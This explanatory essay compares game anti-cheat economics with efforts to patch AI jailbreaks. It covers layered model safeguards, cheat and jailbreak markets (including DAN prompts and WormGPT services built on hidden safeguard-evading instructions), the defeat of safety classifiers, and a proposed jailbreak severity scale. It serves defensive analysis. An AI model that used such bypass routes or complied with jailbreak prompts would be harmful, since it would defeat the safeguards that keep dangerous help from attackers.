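# What the history of game anti-cheat predicts for patching AI jailbreaks

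## How game cheats and AI jailbreaks work

A game cheat is software or hardware that gives a player an advantage the game does not allow. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Game companies have fought cheats for more than two decades with anti-cheat, the software and procedures they use to prevent, detect and punish cheating. AI companies began a similar fight after they released large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to the public. Cheats and jailbreaks are both bypasses, meaning that they get past a defence built to stop them.

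Cheating is older than online play. *Game Security* (Appleby, 2020), an overview for the security firm NCC Group, traces it back to "trainer" programs, such as one for the 1981 game *Castle Wolfenstein*, which gave the player extra lives or items. This didn't affect anyone else, but in online multiplayer games cheaters gained an advantage over other people.

### Client and server

An online game divides its work between the client, which is the player's own machine, and the server, a central machine that all the players' clients connect to. *Source Multiplayer Networking*, Valve Developer Community's documentation for the engine behind *Team Fortress 2* and several other shooters, describes a typical division.

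The match itself runs on the server. By default, the server advances the game in steps of 15 milliseconds, about 67 a second. At each step it processes the players' commands, runs the physics, applies the rules and updates every object. Roughly 20 times a second, it sends each client a snapshot of the world. The client turns the snapshots into picture and sound, reads the keyboard and mouse, and sends the player's input back. An older Valve Developer Community paper, *Server In-game Protocol Design and Optimization*, calls the first clients of this kind "dumb" because they did little more than forward input and draw a list of objects.

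Network delay complicates things. A player with a delay of 150 milliseconds would press the forward key and see nothing happen for 150 milliseconds. So the client runs the same movement code as the server, moves the player at once, and corrects the position later if the server's result differs. Shooting is harder, because the target may have moved by the time the shot reaches the server. The server therefore keeps a one-second history of everyone's positions and estimates when the player fired:

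*command execution time = current server time − packet latency − client view interpolation*

The last term is a short delay, 100 milliseconds by default, that the client adds to draw smooth motion between snapshots. The server moves the other players back to where they were at that moment, tests whether the shot hit, and returns them to their current positions.

Valve doesn't let the client report its own hits, although that would be simpler and more precise, because a player could send false reports. Even if the game on the player's computer were unmodified, a second machine between it and the server could insert fake "hit" messages. Appleby gives the same advice, using the example of a badly designed game in which the client reports that its player has shot someone and dealt 200 damage. The client should instead report only that the player fired in a certain direction, and the server should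 work out the rest. Developers call this an authoritative server.

An authoritative server prevents many cheats, because a player can no longer just declare a kill. But the client still has to receive enough information to draw the world, and it has to send the player's aim. The two dominant cheats in shooters exploit those needs.

A wallhack shows a player the opponents hidden behind walls. If the server sends an enemy's position before that enemy comes into view, the player's computer holds the position in memory without showing it on the screen. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study of 11 popular shooters, describes cheats that extract opponents' locations, health and weapons and display them on the player's screen or map. Paul Chamberlain, who led anti-cheat for Riot Games' shooter *Valorant*, considers wallhacks especially insidious because victims can rarely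 be sure whether an enemy saw them through a wall or noticed that their team attacks the same spot every round.

An aimbot is a program that aims for the player. Crude versions snap the crosshair onto an opponent instantly. According to Collins and colleagues, sellers have largely replaced these with versions that imitate a human hand to avoid notice by other players and automated systems. An aimbot's shots pass the server's hit check because they really do hit. The server receives a legal direction and a legal trigger press, and a single shot gives little sign of whether a person or a program produced them. Detection therefore relies on statistics over many shots or on other players' suspicions. Nearly every cheat that Collins and colleagues found on sale bundled an aimbot with some form of wallhack.

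### The man at the end

Most computer security assumes that the attacker is an outsider. In a man-in-the-middle attack, for instance, an eavesdropper intercepts the connection between a customer and a bank, both of them honest. *Software Protection* (Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues, 2011) describes a less familiar case, the man-at-the-end attack, in which the attacker is the person operating the computer. The defender's software has to run on a machine that the attacker owns and can examine and modify at will.

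Falcarin and colleagues conclude that the problem has no solution under very general conditions, and that nobody should expect protected software to survive unharmed for long once it is in users' hands. They say the defender can only keep watching the attackers and renewing the protection. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) surveyed 88 more recent studies and likewise treats the game client as "fundamentally untrusted".

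The typical cheater is a weaker opponent than the one in this theory, though. People who buy cheats want to download something and play. Collins and colleagues point out that sellers can't practically ask them to install a modified operating system, so the cheat has to run on ordinary Windows, where the defender can hold higher privileges than the attacker.

Those privileges come from a division within Windows. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that ordinary applications run in user mode, where each program gets its own private memory, so a crash stays contained and one program cannot alter another's data without permission from Windows. The core of the operating system and many device drivers run in kernel mode, where all code shares one memory space and one faulty driver can crash the whole computer. Windows normally loads a driver into the kernel only if it carries an accepted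 digital signature. Anti-cheat companies can get their drivers signed, but cheat sellers generally can't. Kernel-level anti-cheat can therefore inspect any program on the machine with access that an ordinary cheat lacks. When Collins and colleagues ran their tests in late 2023, *Counter-Strike 2* kept its anti-cheat in user mode, *Fortnite* used the kernel while the game was running, and *Valorant* loaded its kernel driver as soon as the computer started.

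Collins and colleagues found cheats for every game they studied, even though the kernel advantage should in theory let anti-cheat software stop them. Sources disagree about whether the protection at least hinders cheating. Appleby thinks that hardening the client slows cheat developers, "but not by much", while Collins and colleagues found that cheats cost more where the anti-cheat was technically stronger.

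### How companies guard a hosted model

With a hosted AI model, the defender owns the machine. The company runs the model on its own computers, and the user sends text over the internet and gets text back. There is no game memory to read and no file to swap. The attacker has an account and a prompt to work with. (An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, puts the user back at the end of the line with full control.)

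Companies protect hosted models in layers, on the assumption that each layer will sometimes fail. The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests and then trains it further on prompts designed to trick it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreak prompts with no other layer switched on. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison is somewhat favorable to Astra, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to beat its older models. But half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply practised on them.

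Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that monitor a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and block what looks harmful. Anthropic's first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system that needs less. A small probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it already computes while producing an answer. When the probe flags an exchange, a stronger classifier examines the question and answer together, because a harmful answer can look innocent on its own. The two stages add about 1% to the computation, and in a month of real use they refused 0.05% of harmless requests. OpenAI also uses classifiers that read activations. When one flags an answer, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until another system has checked it.

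Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, its general-purpose model of June 2026, to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this zone a "safety margin". A jailbreak that only slightly reduces what the classifiers block unlocks requests within this margin, which are of little value to the attacker. The margin also causes false positives, in which the system wrongly blocks legitimate users' harmless requests.

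Account monitoring covers a user's activity across conversations. OpenAI gives an account that crosses certain risk thresholds a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. It may then watch the account more closely, restrict it, suspend it, or ban it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity help to accounts the company considers higher risk. Repeated attempts are therefore risky for the attacker even when each one looks minor.

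The last layer restricts who can use the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI vets security professionals and gives them a more permissive configuration called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit (code demonstrating that a software flaw is real) under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, although the model has the ability in both cases. Similarly, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners.

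### What a jailbreak does, and how far it reaches

A jailbreaker looks for a wording that gets the model to comply and its classifiers to let the answer through, without altering the model or its safeguards. Multiple layers of safeguards make this harder because the same wording has to work on all of them. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that one trick is less likely to defeat both.

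Even when a jailbreak gets a model to answer, the answer may be poor. In Anthropic's tests, some jailbreaking methods cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. The size of the drop varied considerably between methods, which worried Anthropic because it suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

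Jailbreaks differ most in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak gets one specific kind of forbidden help. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests without a redesign for each. The difference matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. In OpenAI's model of a biological attack, the attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, and the company worries less about a single answer that slips through. Someone with only narrow jailbreaks would have to find a new one whenever the project reached a new kind of problem.

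Anthropic ranks minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, below narrow harmful ones. It classed a case from June 2026 as minor. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested whether eight other models, most of them older or weaker, could produce the same exploit demonstration, and all eight could. Anthropic was grading its own product, but the test is sensible, because a bypass gives an attacker little if the same result is freely available elsewhere. Anthropic has since built this idea into a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which scores a technique partly on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools and partly on how many different tasks it works for.

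As of June 30, 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any deep learning model, and aims to make finding one slow and laborious.

### The two side by side

| | Game cheat | Jailbreak of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machine | The player owns the computer on which the game and much of the anti-cheat run. The company controls the server. | The AI company owns the computers that run the model and its safeguards. |
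| What the attacker wants | An advantage over other players that lasts from match to match without detection. | Help that the safeguards should refuse, often over many steps. |
| What the defender can see | The input that reaches the server, and whatever the anti-cheat can observe on the player's computer. | Prompts, answers, the model's internal activity and patterns of account use. |
| How the defender repairs a bypass | Fix the game, or obtain a copy of the cheat and write a signature that detects it. | Retrain the model or a safety classifier and deploy the new version centrally. |

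In some ways, the AI company is in a much easier position than the game company, as the table suggests. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique and deployed it for every Fable 5 user, without first having to obtain anyone's software. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

Yet neither industry expects to stop every bypass. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Riot Games' *VALORANT Anti-Cheat* describes a plan to make cheating rare, partly by making cheats prohibitively expensive to develop. Both are trying to increase the money, time, skill and risk needed to get a working bypass and keep it working.

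A defence may make attacks harder only for a short time. Appleby describes the usual sequence with signatures: the game company learns to detect a cheat, the cheat's developer finds out and modifies it, and the company has to obtain the new version and write another signature. The question is therefore which defences have kept attacks harder even after attackers adapted.

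## What cheats cost and what makes them cost more

Cheat sellers advertise their prices, so attacker cost is easier to study in games than in most of computer security. In a 2024 study, Collins and colleagues examined whether cheats cost more, and break down more often, in games with stronger anti-cheat. They collected traffic and price data from 80 cheat-selling websites, ran 14 tests on the defences of 11 popular shooters, and recorded for 37 days which cheats were working.

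### The market

The researchers found about 20 sites through Google, then followed the "similar site" suggestions of SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic, until nothing new turned up. They kept sites with more than 5,000 visits a month and left out Chinese and Korean ones because of the language and different laws.

The sites that sell cheats look like ordinary online shops. They sell subscriptions lasting from one day to three months, accept credit cards and cryptocurrency, and often publish customer reviews. Most have a status page that lists which cheats currently work. Collins and colleagues found no scams or malware on the popular sites, probably because sellers earn far more from subscriptions than they would from fraud.

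A month's access to a cheat cost between $10 and $240. The busiest site, Engine Owning, had about 510,000 visits a month and charged $13.80 on average. Veteran Cheats had about 45,000 visits and charged $128.

Sellers don't publish accounts, so the study estimated each site's revenue:

*monthly revenue = monthly visits × conversion rate × average monthly price*

The conversion rate is the share of visits that end in a purchase. Collins and colleagues used 0.7% to 4%, a range for online shops in general. For Engine Owning, this gives 3,600 to 20,400 buyers and $49,000 to $281,000 a month. For all 80 sites together, it gives 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month and $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. The whole spread comes from the conversion rate, because the visits and prices are the same at both ends.

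The researchers call these figures conservative because they left out Asian sites, private sales on forums and free cheats. They believe the true number of cheaters is above even their upper bound. But the conversion rate they assumed might be too high for this market, because a status page gives paying customers a reason to come back every day without buying anything, and each return counts as a visit. *Watching the Watchers*, a 2025 conference talk by Collins, Muench and Chothia, omits the lower bound and gives "roughly 174,000 people" as the number using cheats from these sites at any time. That figure would require the sites to convert visitors at the top of the assumed range.

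### Checking the estimates against real sales

A lawsuit produced rare data on a cheat seller's actual sales. The game company Bungie sued the operator of Veteran Cheats over cheats for its shooter *Destiny 2* and subpoenaed the payment company Stripe. According to Bungie's *Plaintiff's Motion for Default Judgment Against Defendant Mihai Claudiu-Florentin* (2023), Stripe's data showed 5,848 transactions for either a *Destiny 2* cheat or a premium product that included one as an option. That was 58% more than the maximum of 3,699 that Collins and colleagues' method gave for the same period.

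The method overestimated the value of a sale, however. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Motion for Default Judgment Against Defendant Claudiu-Florentin* (2023) puts the revenue from those transactions at $146,662.28 between November 2020 and July 2022. That is about $25 each, whereas the study's formula uses the site's average monthly price of $128 for every buyer. A day of access cost about $13 to $19 and a month cost $105 to $164. If those were the only products, roughly nine in ten sales must have been for a single day, which explains the gap.

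These two errors partly cancel. At $128 a sale, the study's method would predict between about $83,000 and $474,000 for *Destiny 2* over the period. The real figure falls toward the bottom of that range, so the revenue estimate holds up reasonably well here. The number of buyers is much less certain, since one person buying a day at a time could account for dozens of transactions. The comparison is also limited because Stripe was only one of the site's payment channels and the study measured traffic in 2023, after the sales had taken place.

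The study's own check, using the chat service Discord, is weaker. The researchers counted 1,681 customers online at one moment on the Sky Cheats server, against a prediction of 1,045 to 5,971. That prediction implies about 149,000 monthly visits, but the paper's traffic table lists 197,463 for Sky Cheats, so the range should have been 1,382 to 7,899. The paper also applies the range of 1,045 to 5,971 to a second site, Cheat Army, which had 1,188 customers on Discord. Cheat Army had only 31,100 monthly visits, so its range should have been 218 to 1,244.

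Both counts still fall inside the corrected ranges, so the mistakes matter little. However, a count can easily fall inside a range whose top is nearly six times its bottom.

### Stronger anti-cheat, more expensive cheats

The researchers ranked the defences by imitating the building blocks of cheats with harmless code and watching how each game reacted. They checked whether a game detected altered files, foreign code, tampering with the Windows kernel and analysis tools running alongside it, and whether it banned accounts and whole machines. They ran each experiment in the game's menu and again during play, allowing up to two full matches for a reaction.

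Harsher punishments counted in a game's favor. *Overwatch 2* benefited because it banned accounts for offences that other games let pass and required a new phone number from banned players who wanted to start again.

*Valorant* came first and *Fortnite* second. *Counter-Strike 2* and *Team Fortress 2*, which both use Valve's anti-cheat, tied for ninth. *Battlefield 1* came last, with almost no protection on the player's computer. Games with kernel-level anti-cheat generally ranked higher, but *Overwatch 2*, which had none, outranked *Apex Legends* and *Call of Duty: Warzone*, which did.

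The researchers then averaged each game's cheat prices across 21 of the sites and calculated the ordinary correlation coefficient between price and strength, and between price and popularity. The coefficient runs from −1 (one quantity falls in step as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise in step). Price had a remarkably high correlation with strength, at 0.948, and a correlation close to zero with popularity, at −0.101.

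They also measured uptime, the share of time a cheat is offered as working, by collecting the status pages of nine sites. Uptime had a correlation of −0.765 with anti-cheat strength, meaning that cheats for better-defended games were down more often. The table shows four of the games. Its last column gives an example of how downtime affects a customer who pays $100 for 30 days and gets no refund for the days lost.

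| Game | Strength rank of 11 | Cheats tracked | Mean uptime | Median uptime | Price per working day at $100 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | 1 | 17 | 50% | 52.9% | $6.67 |
| *Fortnite* | 2 | 29 | 69.8% | 85.3% | $4.78 |
| *Counter-Strike 2* | 9 (tied) | 11 | 86.2% | 97.1% | $3.87 |
| *Battlefield 1* | 11 | 3 | 98.0% | 100% | $3.40 |

At the same monthly price, a day with a working cheat costs 72% more in *Valorant* than in *Counter-Strike 2*. The real gap should be larger, because cheats for well-defended games tend to cost more per month.

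Uptime tracks anti-cheat strength less closely than price does. *Battlefield 2042* had the third-strongest anti-cheat, yet its cheats were up 87.7% of the time on average, slightly more than those for *Counter-Strike 2*. Uptime also varied widely between cheats. Every game except *Rainbow Six Siege*, including *Valorant*, had at least one cheat that was up for the entire period. These figures come from sellers' own status pages, and Collins and colleagues could not check them because, for ethical reasons, they did not buy and run the cheats.

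Some of the downtime clearly followed updates. After one small update to *The Finals*, half of the observed cheats went down within a day. A few days later, a larger update that mentioned anti-cheat improvements took five cheats offline, all of which came back within two to seven days.

### How much 11 games can prove

A correlation of 0.948 is unlikely to be luck, even with 11 games. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.81 to 0.99. For uptime, the interval is much wider, from about −0.94 to −0.31. No correlation was found for popularity, but the interval runs from −0.66 to 0.53, so a fairly strong relation in either direction remains possible.

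Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 11 games were independent. Three of the games use Easy Anti-Cheat, and two use Valve's system.

The price averages also make the pattern look neater than the market is. Collins and colleagues first tried to use every cheat's individual price, but the differences between sites swamped the correlations, so they switched to one average per game. Some sites charge the same low price for everything. If those sites don't offer a *Valorant* cheat, the *Valorant* average rises even though no seller has raised a price. (That could itself be an effect of the anti-cheat, if cheap sellers can't keep up with it, but it is a different effect from each seller charging more.)

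Two of the smaller figures in the correlation table can't be right as printed. The paper gives a correlation of 0.443 between price and game age. Price is very strongly correlated with anti-cheat strength, and strength has a correlation of −0.297 with age, so the correlation between price and age can't be higher than about 0.02. The figure for price and the number of available cheats fails the same check. Both figures become possible if their signs are reversed, so they are probably typing errors. The main results don't depend on them.

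A bigger worry is that the strength ranking depends on the researchers' choices. They chose the tests, decided how much a harsh punishment should count, and converted the resulting order to a scale from 0.1 to 0.9. A different but equally reasonable scale would give a different correlation. Some of the reactions were also hard to interpret. *Playing Dirty Without Cheating* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) notes that an anti-cheat may block an action before it becomes worth a ban, and that it isn't always obvious whether a ban has happened.

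The experiments used the researchers' own code, so they couldn't measure how well an anti-cheat recognises known cheats. The study also left out detection on the server, which is *Battlefield 1*'s main protection and one of the four kinds of defence that Alangari and Alharbi distinguish in their review. A company that invests heavily in one defence probably invests in the others, so some of the price difference that the study attributes to software on the player's computer may come from server detection or faster bans.

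Demand could also affect prices, since players of a fiercely competitive game might be willing to pay more for cheats. Collins and colleagues clearly saw this possibility, because they excluded *Escape from Tarkov*, a shooter that heavily punishes losing, as not comparable with the other games.

Still, stronger anti-cheat plausibly does raise cheat prices, and at least one seller has said so. Bungie's motion records that the operator of Veteran Cheats justified his "high prices" by pointing to *Destiny 2*'s complex anti-cheat, which he wrote made good cheats "expensive to create and maintain". His explanation matches the data, though sellers have a motive to make excuses for their prices. Tom Chothia, who co-wrote the study, draws a fair conclusion in the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market*, which is that no game has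 an unbreakable anti-cheat, but cheaters pay a lot more where the defences are stronger. We can't tell from the study how much of the difference comes from any particular defence.

### When a seller keeps going

Why do stronger defences raise prices instead of driving the sellers out? A cheat earns money for each day it works, until the game company detects it. Then the seller has to build or buy another bypass. Carrying on is worthwhile as long as

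*revenue per working day × days until detection > cost of the next bypass + running costs*

where the running costs cover things like the website, customer support and payment fees over the same period.

In an invented example, a seller has 300 customers who each pay $1 a day. The seller spends $10,000 on a bypass and $50 a day on running costs. If the cheat lasts 60 days, it brings in $18,000 against costs of $13,000. If the game company improves its detection and the cheat lasts only 30 days, revenue falls to $9,000 and costs to $11,500, so the seller loses money.

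The seller can quit or charge more. If nobody leaves, $1.28 a day is enough to break even. But some customers will leave, and the rest will have to cover the cost of the bypass, so with 200 customers the break-even price rises to $1.92. A strong enough defence can leave the seller with no price that breaks even, or with only a handful of rich or determined customers.

There does seem to be a more expensive market beyond the public websites. In Tech Edition's *How Riot Games is tackling the rise of video game cheaters*, Riot described "premium" cheats that cost thousands of dollars and go to only a few users. In May 2026, just after blocking some hardware cheats, Riot mocked their owners for buying a "$6k paperweight", according to PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat*. Collins and colleagues excluded hardware cheats and looked only at public websites,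 so their averages leave out this part of the market.

The model might also explain why popularity has so little effect on price. A popular game has more potential customers, so a seller can spread the cost of a bypass over more buyers. But it also attracts more sellers, who split those customers. The study found a moderate correlation of 0.476 between a game's popularity and the number of cheats on offer, which fits this explanation, although 11 games isn't strong evidence.

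A cheat's seller and its developer can be different people. TorrentFreak's *Bungie Requests $12 Million in Damages from Veterancheats* quotes correspondence in which the operator of Veteran Cheats described himself as "a small seller" and said that Bungie should go after the cheat's developer, which he named as ring-1. His *Destiny 2* sales through Stripe came to around $7,000 a month. That might not pay for many bypasses, but a developer who supplies several shops can pool the revenue from all of them.

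Sellers can also move to another game. Veteran Cheats dropped *Destiny 2* after the lawsuit but went on selling cheats for *Valorant*, *Call of Duty* and other games, according to TheGamePost's *Bungie Wins $12 Million Award Against Destiny 2 Cheat Seller VeteranCheats*. A game company can therefore get rid of a seller just by making cheats for its own game a worse business than cheats for other games.

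The inequality omits the defender's costs. Bungie told the court that it had spent at least $2 million on security staff and software to fight *Destiny 2* cheats. That figure covers every seller, so it can't fairly be compared with one shop's $147,000, but a company may cut a defence from its next budget if it costs the company far more than it costs the attackers.

### What counts as a lasting increase

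The same quantities give a break-even cost for each day that the cheat works:

*break-even cost per working day = (cost of the next bypass + running costs) ÷ days until detection*

In the invented example, the improvement in detection raised this from $217 to $383.

A single patch, meaning a change that stops one known bypass, disables the cheat until the seller pays for a new bypass. If the new bypass costs the same as the old one and lasts just as long, the cost per working day returns to its earlier level, and the patch has only caused some downtime. For the cost to stay higher, the new bypass and those that follow must be harder to make, stop working sooner or cost more to run than the old one.

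A defence has therefore produced a lasting cost increase if, once attackers have a working bypass again, the cheapest dependable bypass costs more for each day it works than the cheapest one did before the defence. Cost here includes time, skill and risk as well as money. A jailbreak might cost hours of expert work and lost accounts but have no subscription price.

The word "cheapest" matters because averages can mislead. At $100 a month, the average *Valorant* cheat costs $6.67 per day that it works, but one that never went down would cost $3.33. If reliable cheats are cheap and easy to find, having many broken ones on the market doesn't protect anybody.

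The timing of a measurement also matters. A defence that nobody has beaten after a week may be excellent, or attackers may still be working on it. Prices and uptime on the day after an update show only the immediate disruption. In *The Finals*, five cheats were offline just after the larger update, but a week later all five were back on sale.

By this standard, the Collins study is encouraging but incomplete. It compares different games at one time and has no prices from before any of the defences were introduced. But *Valorant*'s anti-cheat dated from 2020, so sellers had had about three years to adapt when the researchers collected their data. Even so, cheats for the game were expensive and failed half the time.

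Riot's older game *League of Legends* comes closer to a before-and-after test. Cheaters there use "scripts", programs that dodge and aim for them. */dev*, a 2020 article by the Riot engineer mirageofpenguins on the company's anti-cheat work, reported that scripting peaked in April 2016, when 4.4% of ranked games had a cheater and five sellers were openly offering scripts. In June 2018, Riot began to encrypt the game's program heavily to make it harder for cheat developers to understand. That week the rate fell to 0.0%. Riot expected the developers to need six months to get their most common scripts working again, but they needed only about 85 days.

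The encryption gained Riot only one summer, but cheating did not return to its old level afterwards. The number of devices used for scripting stayed nearly constant throughout 2019. The larger sellers no longer tried to evade Riot's detection, and the small private sellers who did try charged as much as $300 for a subscription. Some also demanded a picture of the buyer's driver's license, which was a considerable risk for the buyer. Riot was also banning scripters quickly by then, so the encryption was only part of the cause. Together, the encryption and the bans made undetected cheating more expensive, and it was still more expensive more than a year after developers had restored their scripts.

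The defence that passed the test in 2019 had failed by the time Riot Games replaced it. After nearly six years with the same protection, Riot reported in its */dev* article on the replacement that more than 10% of games at the top ranks had cheaters, and conceded that the old anti-cheat "is beaten". The top ranks aren't typical, so that figure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Even so, because the defence eventually failed, any claim of a lasting increase needs a date.

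## How bypasses are found, shared, sold and reported

How soon a cheat developer has to pay for the next bypass depends partly on how many people have the current one. A free cheat reaches many people, probably including the game company. A private cheat is harder for the company to get, but fewer customers pay for it.

### From a forum to a private sale

A cheat developer first has to work out how the game stores things like players' positions. Much of this work happens in public. Collins and colleagues learned how anti-cheat works largely from five discussion sites, including UnKnoWnCheaTs and MPGH (MultiPlayer Game Hacking). These sites are more for people who want to understand cheats than for people who just want to run them. The researchers thought the sites contained enough information to bypass most anti-cheats.

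Three master's students at Aalborg University in Denmark built a cheat for *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III* and gave it away so that they could survey its users (Künstner, Olsen and Skejø-Andresen, 2024, *From Exploit to Enforcement*). They used the forum UnKnoWnCheaTs, where members posted the technical details that cheats need within a day or two of each game update. Analysing the game without it would have taken far longer. But the game company's threat intelligence team also reads the forum and passes what it finds to the game's developers, who can patch the weakness in the next update.

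A free cheat has the same problem, because the anti-cheat team can download it like anybody else and write a signature that matches every copy. According to Künstner and colleagues, one free release on UnKnoWnCheaTs had 51,000 views and 381 downloads. A single download by the anti-cheat team is enough to put all the other users at risk.

Users also have to trust the developer, because a cheat looks a lot like malware. On VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, 36 of 72 programs flagged the students' cheat, and some smaller forums took it down as a result. At UnKnoWnCheaTs, reviewers examine uploads before members can download them, and the students satisfied them by supplying a version that was easier to inspect.

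No such examiner checks paid cheats, so customers rely on reviews and status pages. Reviews expose sellers who take the money and deliver nothing. A status page warns customers when a cheat has stopped working or become riskier, which could save them from a ban. It also puts the seller's claims in public, where angry customers can contradict them. The game company can also use the page to see which cheats went down after an update.

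Sellers who limit access are trying to keep their cheat away from the game company. Suppose one customer in a hundred passes a copy to the company. A seller with 20 customers has an 82% chance that none of them does, but with 500 customers the chance is less than 1%. If the small seller charges $300 a month and the large one charges $12, both take in $6,000 a month, but the small seller's cheat will probably last much longer.

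The *League of Legends* script sellers who demanded a driver's license were presumably screening for investigators. mirageofpenguins found this amusing because Riot employs plenty of graphic designers who could make a fake one. OpenCritic's *Ever Wonder How Riot Stops Cheaters?* describes a Riot intelligence team that infiltrates people's chats. The screening may therefore do little to keep Riot out, while buyers who send a real license have given a stranger their identity documents. Collecting personal details isn't limited to expensive private cheats. In Japan, Ayahal (2026) reported in *チート産業はeスポーツ市場を超える年間1兆円。『CoD』が"売る側を潰す"全体像公開* that cheat users pay about 6,000 yen (roughly $40) a month and also hand over personal information.

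Larger operations separate the developer from the customers. *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Team Details Its Fight Against an $8.5 Billion* (Kicevski, 2026) summarises the anti-cheat team's account, in which developers sell through main vendors, resellers and support staff. The same cheat may appear under several names, so the market can look more varied than it is. The Collins study counted 17 *Valorant* cheats on nine sites. If some were the same program with different branding, a single detection could have stopped several at once.

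### The same route for a jailbreak

Finding a jailbreak takes much less equipment than finding a game cheat. The attacker doesn't have to take a program apart, and can test an idea by typing it in. A jailbreak is often just text, which anyone can copy and edit.

Early jailbreakers shared their prompts freely. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The prompts dated from December 2022 to December 2023. The title comes from a popular family of prompts that told ChatGPT to play a character who could "do anything now".

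The study found 28 accounts in this crowd that kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Over the year, sharing moved from discussion communities towards websites that collect prompts, where a user can pick up a jailbreak without talking to anyone. Cheats moved similarly from forums to shops, although the prompt sites were mostly free.

These jailbreaks kept working in public for longer than the history of free cheats would suggest. Five of them got answers to about 95% of the forbidden questions from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, where OpenAI could have read it at any time. Seeing a bypass only helps defenders if they act on it, and in 2023 the companies had far fewer safeguards than they have now. The study is therefore good evidence about how people shared jailbreaks, but it can't show how long a public jailbreak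 would last in 2026.

A jailbreak prompt is harder to sell than a game cheat because the buyer sees the whole prompt and can post it publicly. A cheat seller can scramble the program so that it is hard to copy, and can cut off customers who stop paying. A jailbreak seller can get around this problem by keeping the prompt secret and selling access to a model that is already running it. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks described two chatbots offered under the name WormGPT on the cybercrime site BreachForums. Customers used them through the messaging app Telegram. One ran on xAI's model Grok, with hidden instructions meant to get around its safeguards, and the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

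This arrangement hides the prompt from customers, but not from the company that hosts the model. A private cheat can stay on 20 computers that the game company never sees, while a private jailbreak of a hosted model reaches the AI company's computers every time someone uses it. Secrecy therefore protects the jailbreak only until the company's monitoring detects it. The Mixtral version avoids this risk because its seller can run the model without involving the company that made it.

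### What to do with a working jailbreak

A person who finds a jailbreak and doesn't want to sell it can publish it, report it privately or keep quiet. Publishing warns every AI developer at once but lets attackers use the technique until the developers respond. People who publish flaws that game cheats can exploit face a similar dilemma. Künstner and colleagues mention a public list of drivers with known security flaws, which its maintainers keep for defenders but cheat developers also read.

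In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publishing techniques soon after new models come out, claimed to have a technique that worked on all the leading models but decided to withhold it. Withholding keeps the technique from people who would misuse it, at least until someone else finds it. But outsiders can't check a claim about a prompt they haven't seen, or tell whether it unlocks help with seriously harmful requests or only minor ones.

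Anthropic proposed a way to make such distinctions when it brought back Claude Fable 5 after the model's suspension in June 2026. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score requires expert-level output, or help that speeds up experts considerably. If experts have to sort a few good answers from many bad ones, the score is lower.
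- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works for only one software vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to get from the jailbreak to a working attack, assuming that the attacker already knows the technique.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted person has reported and kept confidential, scores zero.

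A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum rating. Anthropic might give a higher rating if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix or becomes worse in combination with another.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same discovery today would involve no capability gain, and the jailbreak would drop to CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

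This is sensible for deciding which reported jailbreaks to fix first. But the scale measures what one jailbreak adds to the help attackers can get elsewhere, so a score can fall without attackers becoming less capable. A rival company's less protected model may now give them the same help, for example. Weak safeguards across the industry would therefore make each company's own jailbreaks look milder.

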